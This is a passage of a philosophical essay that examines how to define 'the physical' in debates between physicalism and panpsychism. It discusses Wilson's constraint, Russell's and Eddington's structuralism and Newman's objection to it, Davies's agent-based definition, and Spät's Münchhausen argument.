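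A recent argument about future physics has a similar limit. Gyenis (2025) argues that special sciences such as psychology depend on both current and future physics, roughly in the sense that physics already captures every empirical difference that those sciences capture. He concludes that theories of the mind will remain empirically dispensable. If he is right, physicalists need not worry that future physicists will have to mention minds to account for their data. But panpsychists do not usually posit basic experience to predict data.

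### Non-mental but not physical

Critics object that even if the restated argument succeeds, its conclusion falls short of physicalism. The German embryologist Hans Driesch thought that every organism has an "entelechy", something that directs its growth and that physics and chemistry cannot account for. Driesch also used entelechies to explain free will, but we can imagine a non-mental one that only directs growth. The non-mental realm could then be complete while physics was not. If pains depended on such entelechies, everything with a non-mental effect could still be non-mental, but few physicalists would think this established their view.

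Panprotopsychism raises the same difficulty. Protomental properties count as non-mental, so a world in which they jointly give rise to pain would count as physical, although Mørch considers physicalism false there. Spurrett would reply that we should exclude whatever each debate requires. Someone arguing about life can add that physics needs no biological categories, and then look for evidence. This is a reasonable method, but it leaves no single thesis of physicalism, only a series of claims about what physics doesn't need.

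### Wilson's combined account

In *On Characterizing the Physical*, Wilson (2005) defines the physical by both physics and the exclusion of the mental. On her account, an entity is physical if and only if present physics, or the ideal physics at the end of inquiry, treats it at least approximately accurately, and it is not fundamentally mental. She calls the second condition the "no fundamental mentality" constraint. The first condition excludes entelechies unless physicists one day include them in their theories, and it gives a more concrete idea of the physical than "non-mental" does.

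The constraint relates to Hempel's dilemma. Wilson denies that defining the physical by future physics leaves the definition without content, since we know that future physics will be a scientific theory of more or less fundamental things. She thinks the real danger is that future physics might include conscious particles. Physicalists, in her words, "need not and should not hand over all authority to physics".

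Montero finds it "oddly ad hoc" to let scientists decide everything about what exists except whether the mental is fundamental. Physicalism would plausibly also be false if particles turned out to be moral agents, or if a new basic force were responsible for our sense of beauty, so Wilson may seem to need a separate constraint for each case. Wilson replies that moral and aesthetic features presuppose minds, so one constraint covers nearly all of them.

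Dowell rejects the constraint altogether. She thinks the concept of the physical doesn't rule out conscious quarks. In her view, the only reason we think they would refute physicalism is that we find it incredible that physicists would ever posit them. Wilson answers that this can't be the reason, because we would find it just as incredible if particles traced out very complex geometric patterns in certain fields, yet nobody would conclude that physicalism was false.

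However, Wilson doesn't claim that the constraint is a permanent part of the meaning of "physical". Chemists once thought that acids by definition contain oxygen, and then found that hydrochloric acid contains only hydrogen and chlorine. Definitions of scientific terms can change with what we know and what we use them for. Wilson argues for the constraint on the grounds that philosophers use "physical" mainly to state the mind–body problem and to distinguish its possible solutions. If physical things could be fundamentally mental, she argues, minds appearing in complex systems need be no stranger than mass appearing in them, and the problem would dissolve.

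Many panpsychists would regard this as a point in their favour, since they make experience basic partly to remove that strangeness. Wilson's argument is therefore a good reason to distinguish the two views in our vocabulary, but it isn't a reason to think that panpsychists are wrong. Her definition makes panpsychism incompatible with physicalism by stipulation. Physicalists who adopt it have to establish that electrons have no experiences before they can conclude that everything is physical. Philosophers who use "physical" more widely, such as Galen Strawson, would not accept the stipulation.

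Spät complained that physicalists cannot say what the physical is. Wilson's constraint does at least let them say what would refute their view, in terms that someone undecided about the mind can understand.

### Do we understand "mental" any better?

All this depends on understanding the mental without relying on the physical. Davies notes that dictionaries usually define "mental" by reference to the mind, in contrast to body and matter. If we then define the physical as the non-mental, the definition is circular. Gouvea (2016), in *Physical Objects, Physical Theories and What Is Physical in Physicalism*, draws a similar conclusion from Gilbert Ryle, who argued that dualists describe the mind largely by denying it the features of bodies, saying that it is not in space, not public and not subject to physical laws. If that is all we know about minds, we must understand the physical first.

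Most defenders of the *via negativa* answer that we can identify the mental by its own marks, such as experience and intentionality (a thought's being about something). Davies replies that these marks identify the mental only for someone who already understands mental life. If intentionality means being directed at an object, a signpost has it too. Saying that there is something pain "feels like" uses another word for the mental.

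Davies is right that these descriptions presuppose some grasp of mental life, but the definition of the physical would be circular only if that grasp depended in turn on the concept of the physical. This seems doubtful for experience. The cook knows what the burn feels like from having it, without contrasting it with matter. Strawson makes this point when he writes that we are directly acquainted with some features of the mental. Ryle's argument is about minds as immaterial things, whereas we can introduce pains without a list of denials.

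The difficulty returns with experiences far removed from our own. Dove and Elpidorou (2021), in *A Dilemma about the Mental*, argue that "mental" faces a dilemma like Hempel's, since claims about the mental are likely to be false if they rely on current ideas and leave too much open if they rely on future ones. The cook's pain is clearly mental whatever psychologists discover, but an electron's supposed experience is not a clear case, because nobody is acquainted with anything so simple. Yet the *via negativa* has to separate the mental from the non-mental at this level, because physicalism is false if the electron has a minimal experience but may still be true if it has only a protomental property.

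| Definition of the physical | Circularity charge | Best reply |
|---|---|---|
| By examples: the sort of property that rocks, tables and their constituents have | We need a grasp of the physical to choose the examples and the relevant resemblances. | We can start from agreed cases and let scientists find out what they share. |
| By space: whatever has a spatial location | "Space" must mean physical space, which we understand through physical objects. | We can locate things without deciding anything about the mind. |
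| As the non-mental, alone or combined with physics | We explain "mental" by contrast with body and matter. | We know experience from having it, at least in our own case. |

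## Does physics describe anything beyond structure?

In the 1920s the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the astronomer Arthur Eddington argued that physics describes how things are related and what they do, but leaves open what they are in themselves. Philosophers now call this view structuralism about physics. On this view, physicists can measure an electron's mass and charge with great precision without learning what those properties are in themselves. If it is right, a definition of the physical that relies on physics leaves something out about every physical thing. Some panpsychists propose that the missing element is experience.

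### Pointer readings and percepts

Eddington (1928), in *The Nature of the Physical World*, considers an examination question about how long an elephant takes to slide down a grassy hillside. The elephant's mass, two tons, is a pointer reading on a weighing machine. The slope, 60°, is the reading of a plumb line against a protractor, and a coefficient of friction replaces the soft turf. The answer is another reading, on the seconds dial of a watch. Eddington concluded that exact science connects pointer readings with other pointer readings, and that the nature of what lies behind them never enters the calculation.

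In *The Analysis of Matter*, Russell (1927) reached a similar conclusion by asking how we know anything about objects outside us. We have percepts, such as patches of colour and noises, and we infer their causes on the principle that different effects have different causes. If I hear three notes of rising pitch, the sound waves that reach my ear must also differ and fall into a corresponding order. It doesn't follow that whatever varies in the waves resembles the pitch I hear, so we can infer how the causes are ordered without learning what they are like.

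Russell called what we can infer "structure" and defined the term exactly. Two systems have the same structure if we can pair their members one to one so that whenever members of the first stand in a certain relation, their partners in the second stand in a corresponding relation, and vice versa. A map shares its structure with the region it represents, and a gramophone record with the music. The groove in the record is nothing like a melody, but its wiggles follow the order of the notes.

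One objection to structuralism is that physicists describe shapes, which seem to be intrinsic, since a ball is round whatever surrounds it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russellian Monism* answers with a distinction that goes back to Leibniz and Kant. An intrinsic property is only *relatively* intrinsic if it holds in virtue of relations, either the thing's own or those of its parts. Roundness is relatively intrinsic because it consists in the distances between the ball's parts. An *absolutely* intrinsic property does not depend on relations in this way. Structuralists can therefore accept that physicists describe shapes, and claim only that they describe no absolutely intrinsic properties.

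### The circle of definitions

Mass looks like a better candidate for an absolutely intrinsic property, but its definition in Newton's system, as Russell presents it, is circular. A body's mass is inversely proportional to the acceleration that a given force produces in it. If the same force accelerates one trolley at 1 metre per second squared and another at 2, the first trolley has twice the mass of the second. Force, in turn, is whatever accelerates a mass. The two definitions, m = F/a and F = ma, are the same equation. Russell regarded force as merely a link between the arrangement of bodies and their accelerations, and noted that nineteenth-century physicists had developed a mechanics without it.

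Eddington found the same circle in electricity. An electric force is something that moves an electric charge, and an electric charge is something that exerts an electric force. The circle is longer in Einstein's theory of gravitation. We calculate gravitational potentials from the intervals between events, and we measure intervals with scales and clocks. Scales and clocks consist of matter, and matter is whatever has mass, momentum and stress, which the theory defines in terms of the potentials. Eddington compared this to a version of "The House that Jack Built" that never reaches Jack. He imagined a listener interrupting to say that he knows what matter is. Eddington replied that matter is then what this listener knows, so the explanation ends in a mind.

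The circularity does no harm in a laboratory, where physicists can weigh a trolley without being told what mass is. It does limit what a definition of the physical can achieve. Someone undecided about the mind can learn from these definitions how anything with mass must behave, but not whether mass is, in itself, a form of experience. *Notes to Neutral Monism* (Stubenberg, 2016) quotes a remark by David Chalmers that distinguishes the role of mass from the property that plays it.

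### Dispositions all the way down

Some philosophers reply that the role is all there is. Pan-dispositionalists hold that every basic property is a disposition, a tendency to behave in a certain way in certain conditions, as a fragile glass tends to break when someone drops it. On their view, anyone who knows everything mass does knows what mass is.

Russell had already argued that we can turn some things into mere laws about other things, but not all of them, or everything in the world would be "each other's washing", as in a village where people live entirely by doing one another's laundry. Howard Robinson developed this difficulty into a regress in 1982. We understand a disposition by what it would bring about. If that is only another disposition, we have to ask what that one would bring about, and so on without end. Simon Blackburn argued similarly in 1990 that we expect something in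 a region of space to explain why certain things would happen there, but physicists who look for it find only further dispositions.

Alexander Bird replied in 2007 that a closed web of dispositions can determine what each of them is, provided no two occupy the same kind of place in it. Suppose there are only three properties, P, Q and R, and the only facts about them concern which produces which. If P produces Q, Q produces R and R produces P, the pattern is a ring. Turning the ring by one place leaves the pattern unchanged, so nothing in it distinguishes P from Q or R. But if P also produces R, then P is the only one that produces two things, R is the only one produced by two things, and Q is the only one to which neither applies. Each property can now be identified by its place in the web, even though all three are still defined only by their relations to one another.

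Whether the actual web of physical properties has the asymmetry Bird needs depends on the physics. In electromagnetism alone, swapping all positive and negative charges would leave every force the same. The weak nuclear force acts differently on positive and negative charges, so a web that includes it may have the asymmetry.

Bird's reply answers the charge of circularity, but many people will still feel that a world of pure dispositions contains nothing that has those dispositions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Russellian monists, who fill the gap left by physics with properties relevant to consciousness, find such a world implausible because it seems to lack substance and qualities. This is more an intuition than an argument, and pan-dispositionalists don't share it. In *How Exactly does Panpsychism Help Explain Consciousness?*, Goff sensibly does not rest his panpsychism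 on it. He allows that pan-dispositionalism may be coherent and asks which view is more attractive as a theory.

### Newman's objection

The mathematician Max Newman raised a more precise objection to structuralism. Russell wanted to make claims about things that nobody perceives. As Demopoulos and Friedman, in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*, point out, the book marks his rejection of phenomenalism, the view that only percepts and other mental events exist. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, argued that if we know only the structure of the unperceived world, we know almost nothing about it. His argument runs as follows:

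1. To know only the world's structure is to know that *some* relation R gives it a certain structure, W, and to know nothing else about R.
2. On Russell's own definition, a relation between two things is simply a set of pairs. Any set of pairs counts, even if the things in it have nothing to do with one another.
3. Take any collection with as many members as W has places, and assign one member to each place.
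4. Let R hold between two members whenever W connects their places. By step 2 this is a genuine relation, and it gives the collection the structure W.
5. Therefore every collection of the right size has the structure W, and someone who says that the world has it says only how many things there are.

Suppose the structure is that of a queue of three, in which x comes before y and y before z. A teaspoon, the moon and Napoleon have this structure under the relation that holds from the teaspoon to the moon, from the moon to Napoleon, from the teaspoon to Napoleon, and nowhere else. Three things form nine ordered pairs, counting each thing paired with itself, so there are 2⁹ = 512 relations among them. Six of these are queues, one for each order of the three things, and any other trio also has six.

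The statement "some relation puts these three things in order" is therefore true of any three things. But "weight puts these three things in order" specifies the relation, so it can be false, for example, if two of them weigh the same.

Newman's objection is also a problem for defining the physical as whatever belongs to something with the structure that physics describes. By this definition, a world containing only immaterial souls would be physical if it had the right number of them. Physicalism would then be trivially true again, this time regardless of what future physicists discover.

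Russell conceded the point in a letter to Newman of 24 April 1928. He admitted that his statements about structure were either false or trivial, and added, "I am somewhat ashamed at not having noticed the point for myself." Landini argues in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy* that a crucial "not" is missing from the printed text of the letter. Russell explained that he had never really meant that we know *only* structure. He had assumed that perceived and unperceived events can overlap in space and time, and that we can perceive this overlapping.

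### Which relations count?

To escape the objection, a structuralist has to say more about R. Newman first considered counting only "real" relations, excluding those that are nothing more than a list of pairs. He showed that this excludes too little. Suppose we name four events a, α, β and γ, and we want a real relation that holds between a and each of the others but not among those three. "Denoted by letters of different alphabets" is such a relation. It is trivial, but it is not just a list of pairs. A defender would therefore have to require that R be important as well as real, and Newman thought it absurd to treat importance as a basic feature of the world.

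In 1983 David Lewis accepted something close to what Newman had thought absurd. He argued that some properties and relations are "natural", meaning that they mark genuine similarities among things, whether or not anyone takes an interest in them. Mass is plausibly natural, while being either a teaspoon or a moon is not. If R has to be natural, the claim that R gives the world the structure W can be false, and the claim doesn't refer to a subject. But Lewis relied on physicists to discover which properties are natural, so anyone who uses naturalness to explain what physicists describe must understand it independently of physics. Lewis was willing to leave it undefined. Newman had also noticed that even if there is a privileged class of relations, we would need evidence that relations in that class don't give the world all the other possible structures too.

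A structuralist might instead say that R is causation. Physicists describe how earlier events bring about later ones, which is more than claiming that events stand in some relation or other. Newman took Russell to have a causal relation in mind and replied with a dilemma. If "causal" is only a name for whatever relation produces the structure, the claim is as empty as before. If we know something about what causation is, we know more than structure. The second option is better, and current structuralists in effect take it when they say that physics describes spatiotemporal structure and dynamics. A philosopher who treats causation as basic can take this option without mentioning a subject.

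Newman thought that we must know the relation directly. We would learn what it is for events to be close together from percepts that occur close together, then apply the notion to events that nobody perceives. Pashby, in *Understanding Russell's Response to Newman*, argues that Russell's book already contained the means to avoid the objection, because in it Russell held that we perceive some relations.

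This solution does bring in a subject, because the relation differs from its trivial rivals in that someone has perceived it. But the subject only helps to give the word for the relation its meaning. Someone can learn "next to" from two cups on a table, and then say truly that two atoms were next to each other before there was any life. Spät's complaint that physicalists rely on a subjective perspective they leave out of their picture therefore needs a further argument. Newman did see a danger for Russell here, because if we can know one non-structural feature of the world directly, someone may ask why we can't know others the same way. Newman thought this would encourage idealists.

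### From structure to experience

Because of Newman's objection, structuralists have to admit that we know more than a bare pattern. But physics may still not tell us what the related things are in themselves, and Russellian monism is a proposal for filling that gap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the view combines three claims: physics describes only structure and dynamics, further properties (often called "quiddities") underlie that structure, and those properties are relevant to consciousness. Many Russellian monists think quiddities at least partly constitute consciousness.

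In the panpsychist version, the quiddities are themselves experiences. Goff stresses that on this view an electron's mass *is* a form of experience, not a property it has in addition to one. Physicists describe what that experience does. This explains why no instrument registers experience as a separate quantity. It also gives panpsychists an answer to the causal argument for physicalism. The cook's pain belongs to what the events in the nerves are in themselves, so it isn't a second cause of the arm's movement alongside them.

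Eddington attributed a mental nature to matter because he thought our only clue to its nature came from our own minds. A physicist who examines a living brain finds atoms much like those in a stone, but each of us knows from our own case that the brain being measured belongs to something that thinks. Eddington thought it "rather silly" to suppose that matter has some concrete nature at odds with thought, and then to wonder where thought comes from. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on panpsychism, Leibniz also found no nature except a mental one for the basic elements of his system.

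Russell was more cautious. He agreed that, apart from our own percepts, we know physical things only in the abstract, but he didn't accept the philosophical arguments that all reality must be mental. Howell (2014) remarks that it is unclear whether Russell ever held the view now named after him.

Russellian monism may be a kind of physicalism, depending on whether "physical" covers only the roles that physicists describe or also the properties that play them, called quiddities. If it covers only the roles, a physical duplicate of the cook might have something else playing them and feel no pain, so physicalism would be false. If it also covers quiddities, the duplicate has the cook's experiences, and physicalism and panpsychism could both be true. Wilson's condition that nothing physical is fundamentally mental rules out this combination, but not every version of Russellian monism, because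 quiddities need not be experiences. Alter and Coleman point out in *Russellian Physicalism and Protophenomenal Properties* that there is also a physicalist version.

Howell has questioned the causal advantage that Russellian monists claim. Suppose one quiddity underlies negative charge in our world, but a different one could have done so without changing how anything moves. Then it seems to make no difference which quiddity is there, and experience is "just along for the causal ride". That conclusion doesn't follow, because a replaceable quiddity can still be a cause, just as an employee still does the work even if someone else could do it equally well. Some Russellian monists instead deny that a different quiddity could have played the role.

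The step to panpsychism is much weaker where it relies on our ignorance. If we know nothing about what electrons are in themselves, we have no more reason to think that they have experiences than to think that they don't. Russell likewise wrote that we do not know whether the rest of the physical world is very different from percepts. Our ignorance does mean that physicalists can't object that physicists have found matter to be the wrong sort of thing to have experience, but the lack of that objection is not evidence for panpsychism.

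Panpsychists can answer that we are not completely ignorant of matter's intrinsic nature, because we know one case of it, our own experience. However, that case is a biased sample. We can know an intrinsic nature by having it only if it is experiential, so we would find experience in the one place we can look, whatever the rest of matter was like.

A better argument for panpsychism is that matter is the same everywhere. The carbon in a brain was recently in food, and it would be odd if carbon had one nature in bread and another in a nerve cell. But a person feels a pain as a whole, which doesn't reveal the nature of any single atom. Eddington himself agreed with Russell's warning that part of a mental state need not be a mental state. So carbon could have the same protomental nature in both places and make up experience only in the brain. To rule this out, panpsychists need a separate argument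 that experience cannot arise from what lacks it.

Panpsychists can also appeal to simplicity. Goff argues that dualists need two radically different kinds of basic property, whereas panpsychists need only one. Panpsychists also attribute to all matter a nature that we already know exists, while panprotopsychists must posit one that nobody has encountered. This is a legitimate reason to prefer panpsychism, but its strength depends on how much an electron's experience resembles ours. Amy Kind has argued that if the properties of particles differ enough from familiar experiences, we may doubt that they deserve to be called experiences at all, and in that case panpsychists have posited an unknown nature too.

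## Can the physical be defined by what an agent can touch and observe?

People pick up stones and look at them long before they learn any physics. Davies criticizes the definitions of the physical by theory, by examples, by space and by contrast with the mental, and instead bases a new definition on this familiarity, which he presents as non-circular. He argues that even physicists have to take this familiarity for granted. If apples and instruments could not affect us, nobody could observe anything, and if we could not move them about, nobody could do experiments.

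### Three stages

At the first stage, to be physical is to be manipulable and observable. This lets in too much, because we can also manipulate beliefs, feelings and social norms, as advertisers do. Davies therefore requires *bodily* manipulation, the kind we carry out by grasping or pushing something. "Physically manipulable" would repeat the word he is defining, whereas "bodily" refers to an agent, a being that can act on things with its body and perceive them. Observation must also be public and take place through the bodily senses. We can hear the cook shout and see the hand jerk away from the pan, but we can't see or hear the pain.

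The second stage adds things that nobody can touch or see. Some are too small or too far away, but we could observe and handle them with the right technology. Others count as physical because a theory posits them to explain how apples and rocks behave. But many theories explain the behaviour of things we can touch. An economist, for example, may explain why a crowd crosses the street by positing a lower price on the other side.

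Davies can't limit the second stage to *physical* theories without arguing in a circle, so he turns to history. Since Galileo and Descartes, he says, physicists have studied only properties that exist independently of the people investigating them, such as mass and location. They have set aside whatever is "agent-dependent", meaning that it could not exist without agents of some kind. His examples are meanings, values, intentions and felt qualities. In the final version, something is physical if it satisfies A, or both B and C:

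- A. People can handle it bodily and observe it publicly, either directly or by extending their abilities with technology.
- B. A theory posits it to explain how the things in A work.
- C. It does not depend on agents in a way that rules out bodily handling and public observation.

The qualification in C is meant to cover things like eyes. No eye could exist without a creature to grow it, but a surgeon can touch one, so eyes are physical.

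### Evidence from children

Davies supports the first stage with research by the psychologists Susan Carey and Henry Wellman. According to Carey, children classify cars, trees, heat, light and shadows as physically real, but not sadness, ideas or dreams. They judge this largely by whether people can perceive a thing objectively and whether it interacts with other things. Carey writes that a real thing "cannot be moved or changed just by thinking about it". Wellman reports that preschool children learn to contrast private, immaterial thoughts with objects that people can touch and observe together.

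Wellman and David Estes found in 1986 that even three-year-olds can tell a dog from a thought about a dog. This was not always the accepted view. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Jean Piaget claimed in 1929 that young children think dreams are actual pictures shown to their sleeping eyes.

Children also seem to reason as clause B describes. Lane and Shafto (2017) showed 48 children, aged two to four and a half, a box that sometimes lit up, without telling them about any invisible substance. Children as young as three inferred that such a substance was present when the box lit up and absent when it didn't.

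These findings are good evidence that people can draw the distinction without knowing any physics, but weaker evidence for Davies's further claim that the concept of an agent comes before the concepts of the physical and the mental. Carey (1994), in *Does learning a language require the child to reconceptualize the world?*, argues that young infants have the concept of a physical object, which they use to tell things apart and to recognize the same thing again. *Are Children with Autism Superior at Folk Physics?* (1997) places infants' grasp of physical causes before their grasp of agents, which appears by about twelve months. It also describes Alan Leslie's proposal that infants have two independent mechanisms, one for understanding bodies and one for understanding minds. If Leslie is right, an infant could understand objects without understanding agents.

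Davies could reply that an infant's concept of an object is not yet the concept of the physical, which children acquire later, together with the concept of the mental. *Précis of The Origin of Concepts* (Carey, 2011) fits this reply, since it holds that some concepts are innate while others need a qualitative change in how children think. But then the evidence shows only that the concepts of the physical and the mental develop together. A baby who reaches for a cup is already an agent but may not have the concept of an agent.

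### Trying the definition on cases

Electrons are too small to touch, but they are physical under A by extension, because anyone can steer a beam of them with a magnet and watch the bright spot move across a screen. They also satisfy B and C, because physicists posit them to explain how lamps and magnets work, and electrons existed before agents did.

Dark matter was a problem for the definition by examples because it may have a property that no rock or table has. On Davies's definition, it is physical because astronomers posit it to explain how galaxies move. Buridan's impetus, Stoljar's counterexample to Hempel's two definitions, also counts as the right sort of property, because B doesn't require the theory of impetus to be true.

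A price is not physical. We can handle coins and read a price tag, but a visitor who knew nothing about buying and selling would find only ink on the tag. C excludes prices because there would be none without agents. Physicalists can accept this, since they claim only that prices depend on physical things. But any two shoppers can agree on what the coffee costs, so people can publicly check something that depends on agents. Davies therefore has to base the definition on the bodily senses rather than on agreement.

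Davies also discusses radium atoms, which decay at random moments with no known underlying cause. Suppose someone suggested that each atom decides when to decay. Nobody could publicly observe such an act of will, even in principle, so it would not be physical. Davies thinks physicists would treat the suggestion as a sign that their science was incomplete. Kepler once explained the planets' motion by a "moving soul", which later became a "motive power", a forerunner of Newton's gravity.

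The cook's pain is the hardest case. We might posit it to explain why the hand moves, which satisfies B, but it depends on the cook and nobody else can observe it, so it fails C. This seems to make physicalism about pain false by definition. Davies answers that he is describing pains as we understand them before we have a theory about them. If a pain turned out to be identical with a process in the nerves, scientists could observe that process, and the pain would be physical under A. Similarly, someone might leave the mayor off a list of people she has met, then learn that the man she talks to at the bus stop is the mayor.

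We infer both pains and electrons from their effects, but a comparison by Feigl, an Austrian-American philosopher and former member of the Vienna Circle, suggests a reason to treat them differently. We infer that someone has a brain, and we could confirm this independently by opening the skull. We also infer feelings from behaviour, but there is no independent public check on this inference unless feelings are identical with something in the brain or in behaviour.

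Panpsychism is a more serious problem for the definition. Davies says that if physicalism is true, panpsychism is clearly false. But he describes agents as beings that act, observe, think and reason, and an electron with a minimal experience does not observe, think or reason. Its experience could exist in a world without agents, so C would not exclude it. We could stretch "agent" to cover anything that has experiences, but then C would come close to Wilson's condition that nothing physical is fundamentally mental. It would no longer be an alternative to defining the physical by contrast with the mental.

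A different difficulty comes from Russellian monists who say that an electron's mass *is* a form of experience. Scientists can measure mass publicly, so it satisfies A whatever it is in itself, just as the pain would if it were a process in the nerves. Physicalism and panpsychism could then both be true. Davies admits that the case of Russellian monism is "less clear".

The definition can also exclude things that have nothing to do with the mind. Imagine a kind of particle that never affects, directly or indirectly, anything we can handle or observe. No technology could let us observe it, and no theory would need it to explain the behaviour of anything else, so it would fail both A and B. If such particles existed, physicalism would be false on this definition, even if the particles were mindless.

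### Agents and bodies

One dictionary that Davies cites defines "physical" as relating to the body as opposed to the mind. If a body is just the physical part of an agent, his definition is circular. He therefore denies that we can define an agent as a being with mental and physical properties. He says we have to understand agents first and then distinguish their bodily and mental sides. But he leaves the analysis of "agent" for later work, so his claim to avoid circularity depends on a concept he has not yet explained. Davies's paper has a 2023 issue date but went online only in July 2025, and no published reply seems to have appeared.

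Perhaps we don't need an analysis of bodies. A baby finds out which hands are hers by moving them, and she can push a cup off a table without any theory. One objection is that I can also pick up an apple with my hand in a dream, so I must already know which hands are physical. But the requirement of public observation excludes the dream apple, because nobody else can see it. Clause A therefore passes the test that someone undecided about the mind could apply it, since dualists, idealists and physicalists can all agree about which apples they can pick up. Clause C does less well, because they may disagree about what counts as an agent.

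Davies rejects as too quick the argument that, if we can't understand "physical" without already understanding agents, physicalists defeat themselves by saying that agents are wholly physical. Physicalists can reply that we need not come to understand things in the order in which they depend on one another. People first knew heat by feeling warm, but heat in a gas is still the motion of its molecules. Similarly, agents could be indispensable to our concept of the physical and still consist of nothing but particles.

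### The physical as the objective

Davies's requirement of public observation is related to an older idea, that the physical is the objective, or what we can understand from any point of view. Nagel describes this conception of the physical world in a 1979 lecture, printed in *The Tanner Lectures on Human Values*. In this conception, the world has no center, because nothing in it is arranged around an observer. Nagel also calls it "in a sense featureless", because colours and other perceptual qualities belong to the mind. Creatures to whom everything looked different could share our physics, provided they were rational and could use numbers. McGinn, in *Concepts of the Physical World*, similarly describes the idea of a mathematical conception that we might share with Martians. Unlike Davies's definition, this conception does not depend on touch and sight.

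The worry about circularity is that "objective" may mean only "not subjective", and Nagel's description encourages it by mostly listing what the physical world lacks. Howell (2009), in *The Ontology of Subjective Physicalism*, states a condition that uses neither word. A theory is objective only if nobody has to be in a state of a given kind to fully understand states of that kind. I can learn from a book what a salt pill does to my blood, and swallowing one would teach me nothing more. If nobody can fully understand pain without having been in pain, no objective theory of pain is complete. Someone undecided about the mind can apply this condition, although it presupposes a person who understands theories, much as Davies's definition presupposes a person who handles things.

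Howell nevertheless refuses to define the physical as the objective. He believes that the world is wholly physical, and also that we can fully grasp some physical states only by being in them. If "physical" meant "objective", these beliefs would contradict each other, and a limit on our understanding would determine what exists. He therefore wants a definition of physicalism that does not refer to knowledge. In his version of the *via negativa*, the basic physical things are those that are fundamental, contingent and neither phenomenal nor intentional.

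An example that Howell quotes suggests that objectivity is also too weak a criterion for being physical. Suppose that mental processes take place in a non-material substance called "ectoplasm", which has its own hidden structure and laws. Students could learn these laws from a textbook, as they learn chemistry. If being objective were enough to be physical, ectoplasm would be physical, and this form of dualism would count as physicalism.

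Feigl distinguished two senses of "physical". In the first, a term is physical if its meaning has logical connections, strict or merely probable, with the language people use to report observations they can share. This broad sense includes the theoretical concepts of psychology and the social sciences. In the second, concepts are physical if they suffice to explain what we observe in lifeless nature. Feigl guessed that the two senses cover the same theoretical concepts, but the second is narrower if something genuinely new emerges in organisms, minds or societies. His comparison lets physicalists make a definite claim about living things without listing the contents of physics, much as Dahan later did with hurricanes and humans.

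But the first sense does not tell us whether experience is physical. Feigl thought we could define intelligence in terms of shared observations, and that perhaps the central puzzle about the mind is whether we can do the same for feelings. In his example, a doctor about to lance an abscess says, "This will hurt." Only the patient can directly verify the prediction, yet both are talking about the same pain. Public evidence therefore bears on pains, but it doesn't follow that pains are publicly observable.

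Measurement is a stricter test than shared observation. Jalloh defines physicalism as the thesis that physical quantities can describe every object, and characterizes these quantities as the ones that measurement procedures determine. But when hospital patients rate their pain from 0 to 10, they also follow a procedure that yields a number. We could exclude pain ratings by requiring that anyone be able to take the reading, but this brings back Davies's condition of public observation.

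Howell later proposed a positive definition in *Consciousness and the Limits of Objectivity* (2013). According to Brown's review, Howell defines a basic physical property as one that we can describe completely by its implications for how things are distributed over space and time. A magnetic field plausibly meets this condition, because there seems to be nothing more to it than what it would make charges and magnets do. The painfulness of pain does not meet it if, as dualists say, a description of every movement it causes would leave out how it feels.

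This definition separates physicalism from Russellian panpsychism, which Davies's clause A fails to do. If charge were in itself a form of experience, there would be more to it than its effects on where things go, so it would not be purely physical. But the same seems to be true if charge had a hidden, entirely mindless nature, and that would be a strange reason to reject physicalism. Brown also objects that if spacetime itself were conscious, Howell would have to specify that he meant *physical* space, which would make his definition circular again.

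## Does physicalism need the subjective perspective it leaves out?

Davies's definition of the physical depends on agents, but he does not think this refutes physicalism. Spät thinks that physicalists rely on a perspective in a more damaging way. The point of his comparison with Baron Münchhausen is that the baron would have needed something outside himself to hold on to. For physicalists, as Barthelmeß and colleagues present the argument, the subjective perspective plays that part. The argument runs roughly as follows:

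1. Physicalists have access to the world only from a subjective perspective.
2. They admit into their description of the world only what people can verify objectively and express in mathematics.
3. No description of that kind includes a subjective perspective.
4. Therefore physicalists leave out of their description something they needed in order to give it.

This conclusion is awkward for physicalists, but it doesn't imply that physicalism is false. Spät can conclude that it is false because the physicalism he attacks includes the claim that science can describe everything. If there are subjective perspectives and no scientific description includes them, that claim is false. But then his argument rests almost entirely on premise 3. A kind of rock that no scientist could ever describe would refute this physicalism just as well, even though nobody needs such a rock to do physics.

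If physicalists need a perspective, they can't reply that there are no perspectives. The German philosopher Robert Spaemann makes a related point in his foreword to *Post-Physikalismus* (Knaup, Müller and Spät, 2014), a collection of essays against physicalism. If people study themselves only as objects, he writes, they conclude that they are not what they take themselves to be. But then science isn't what people take it to be either, since it is something people do.

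Few physicalists are open to Spaemann's objection. According to List, only a few, perhaps including the philosophers Patricia and Paul Churchland, deny that many or most mental properties are real. Even someone who denied that experience exists could reply that a brain registers its surroundings as a camera does, and that a scientist needs no other access to the world.

### Schopenhauer and the baron

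Arthur Schopenhauer had already used the Münchhausen image against materialism in the nineteenth century, in section 7 of *The World as Will and Representation*. He imagines a materialist who starts from bare matter and derives mechanics, chemistry, plants, animals and finally knowledge. At this last step, he says, we would laugh like the Olympian gods, because the materialist claimed to start from matter alone but was thinking all along of matter as someone sees, feels and understands it. The starting point already included knowledge, so the derivation is circular. Schopenhauer compares the materialist to Münchhausen on horseback in the water, lifting the horse with his legs and himself by his pigtail.

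Schopenhauer's conclusion was much stronger than Spät's. He held that there is "no object without a subject", and that the existence of the whole world depends on the first eye that opened, even if it belonged to an insect. But he also accepted that lifeless matter came before life, and he saw the difficulty this raised: a long history came before the first eye, yet on his view that history existed only for an eye. He answered that time itself exists only for a knower, and that the world as it is in itself is something else, which he called will.

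Spät can't use Schopenhauer's principle, since he believes in electrons that existed long before any physicist. He could reply that there have always been subjects, because electrons have minds of a sort, but the rudimentary mentality he attributes to electrons is not knowledge of a world, which the principle requires. Schopenhauer also accused Johann Gottlieb Fichte, who had tried to derive the world from the subject, of making the materialists' mistake in reverse, because he thought there is no subject without an object either.

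Spät does borrow from Schopenhauer elsewhere. In *Gradueller Panpsychismus* he calls the mind–body problem a "world-knot", which is Schopenhauer's word.

The "Münchhausen trilemma", which the German philosopher Hans Albert made famous, is a different argument. Albert observed that anyone who tries to prove a statement conclusively must argue in a circle, give reasons forever, or stop at something unproved. This problem applies to all justification, so it affects panpsychists as much as physicalists, and it doesn't involve subjective perspectives.

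Spät's complaint could mean that we need a perspective to know the physical world, that some facts can be known only from a perspective, or that some facts are themselves first-personal.

### The map and the mapmaker

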